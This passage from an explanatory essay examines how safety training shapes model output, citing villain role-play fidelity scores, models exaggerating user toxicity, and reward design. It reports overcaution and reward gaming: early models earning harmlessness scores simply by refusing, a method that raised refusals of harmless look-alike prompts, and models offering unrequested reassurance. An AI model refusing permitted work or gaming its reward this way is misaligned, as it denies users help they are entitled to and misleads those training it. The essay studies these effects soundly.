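Fiction is a harder case, because a convincing character may need to be cruel. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading chatbots play 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally into four moral levels. A judge model listed every way in which a performance departed from the character and rated each departure's severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

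fidelity = 5 − 0.5 × total severity − 0.1 × worst severity + 0.15 × number of turns

A character who speaks four times and has two lapses, with severities of 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The models didn't usually fail by making villains too polite. In one scene, two scheming rulers are supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The less realistic version was more openly abusive, so a toxicity classifier might well have rated the better one as less toxic.

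Yi and colleagues think that safety training suppresses deceit and manipulation more than plain aggression. That would fit this example, but they didn't compare any model with and without safety training. Subtle villains may instead be harder to write and may be rarer in training data, since villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset. Yi and colleagues also say that strongly safety-trained models are affected most, citing the low villain scores of Claude models. But Qwen3-max had the lowest villain score and the largest drop between flawed but good characters and egoists. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop of 0.48 was close to the average of 0.43.

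Models can also be more toxic than the people they imitate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models wrote replies in the style of real social media users after seeing some of their posts. Nearly all the models tended to write replies that were more toxic than the users' own posts, as measured by Perspective. Reducing toxicity could make such imitations more realistic, at least until they became less toxic than the users' posts.

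### Does the reward explain the difference?

These results suggest that safer answers keep their content when training rewards useful safe answers, and lose some of it when training rewards only the absence of harm. Bai and colleagues' early models fit the second case, because they could get a high harmlessness score just by saying "I can't answer that." OpenAI's matched models are the best evidence for the first, but their supervised examples changed along with the reward, so we can't attribute the result to the reward formula alone.

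Rewarding usefulness isn't always enough. SAVeR², the training method for reasoning models, rewarded useful answers to harmful prompts, yet it greatly increased refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Training on similar harmless prompts only partly corrected this. The reward has to cover the harmless questions that a cautious model is likely to refuse.

The reward also has to distinguish useful content from text that merely sounds considerate. Constitutional AI rewarded engagement with the user, and with too much training the model learned to reassure people who hadn't asked for it. Such reassurance would be less likely to score well with a grader who counts correct steps, names and figures.

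A direct test would train three copies of a model on the same prompts, rewarding one for safety, one for helpfulness and one for the product of the two scores. People who didn't know which copy wrote each answer could then count the correct, relevant details. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

If the explanation is right, reducing toxic language should usually remove less content than withholding dangerous information, since a polite answer about a contract can include every fact in an insulting one. The main exceptions are requests for the offensive language itself, such as when a novelist asks for a bigot's dialogue or a moderator asks what a slur means.
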